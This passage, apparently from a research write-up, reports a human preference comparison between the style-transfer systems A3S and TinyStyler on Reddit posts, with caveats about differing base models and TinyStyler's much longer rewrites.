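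People then compared A3S with TinyStyler, a small model trained to imitate writers from a few examples, on Reddit posts. They preferred A3S in 114 of 210 judgments and TinyStyler in 71, with 25 ties, even though TinyStyler was trained on data from the same source. However, TinyStyler is not preference-tuned, and the two systems use different base models. TinyStyler's rewrites also averaged 4.4 times the length of the originals, compared with 1.26 times for A3S, so the raters may have been reacting partly to the extra length.
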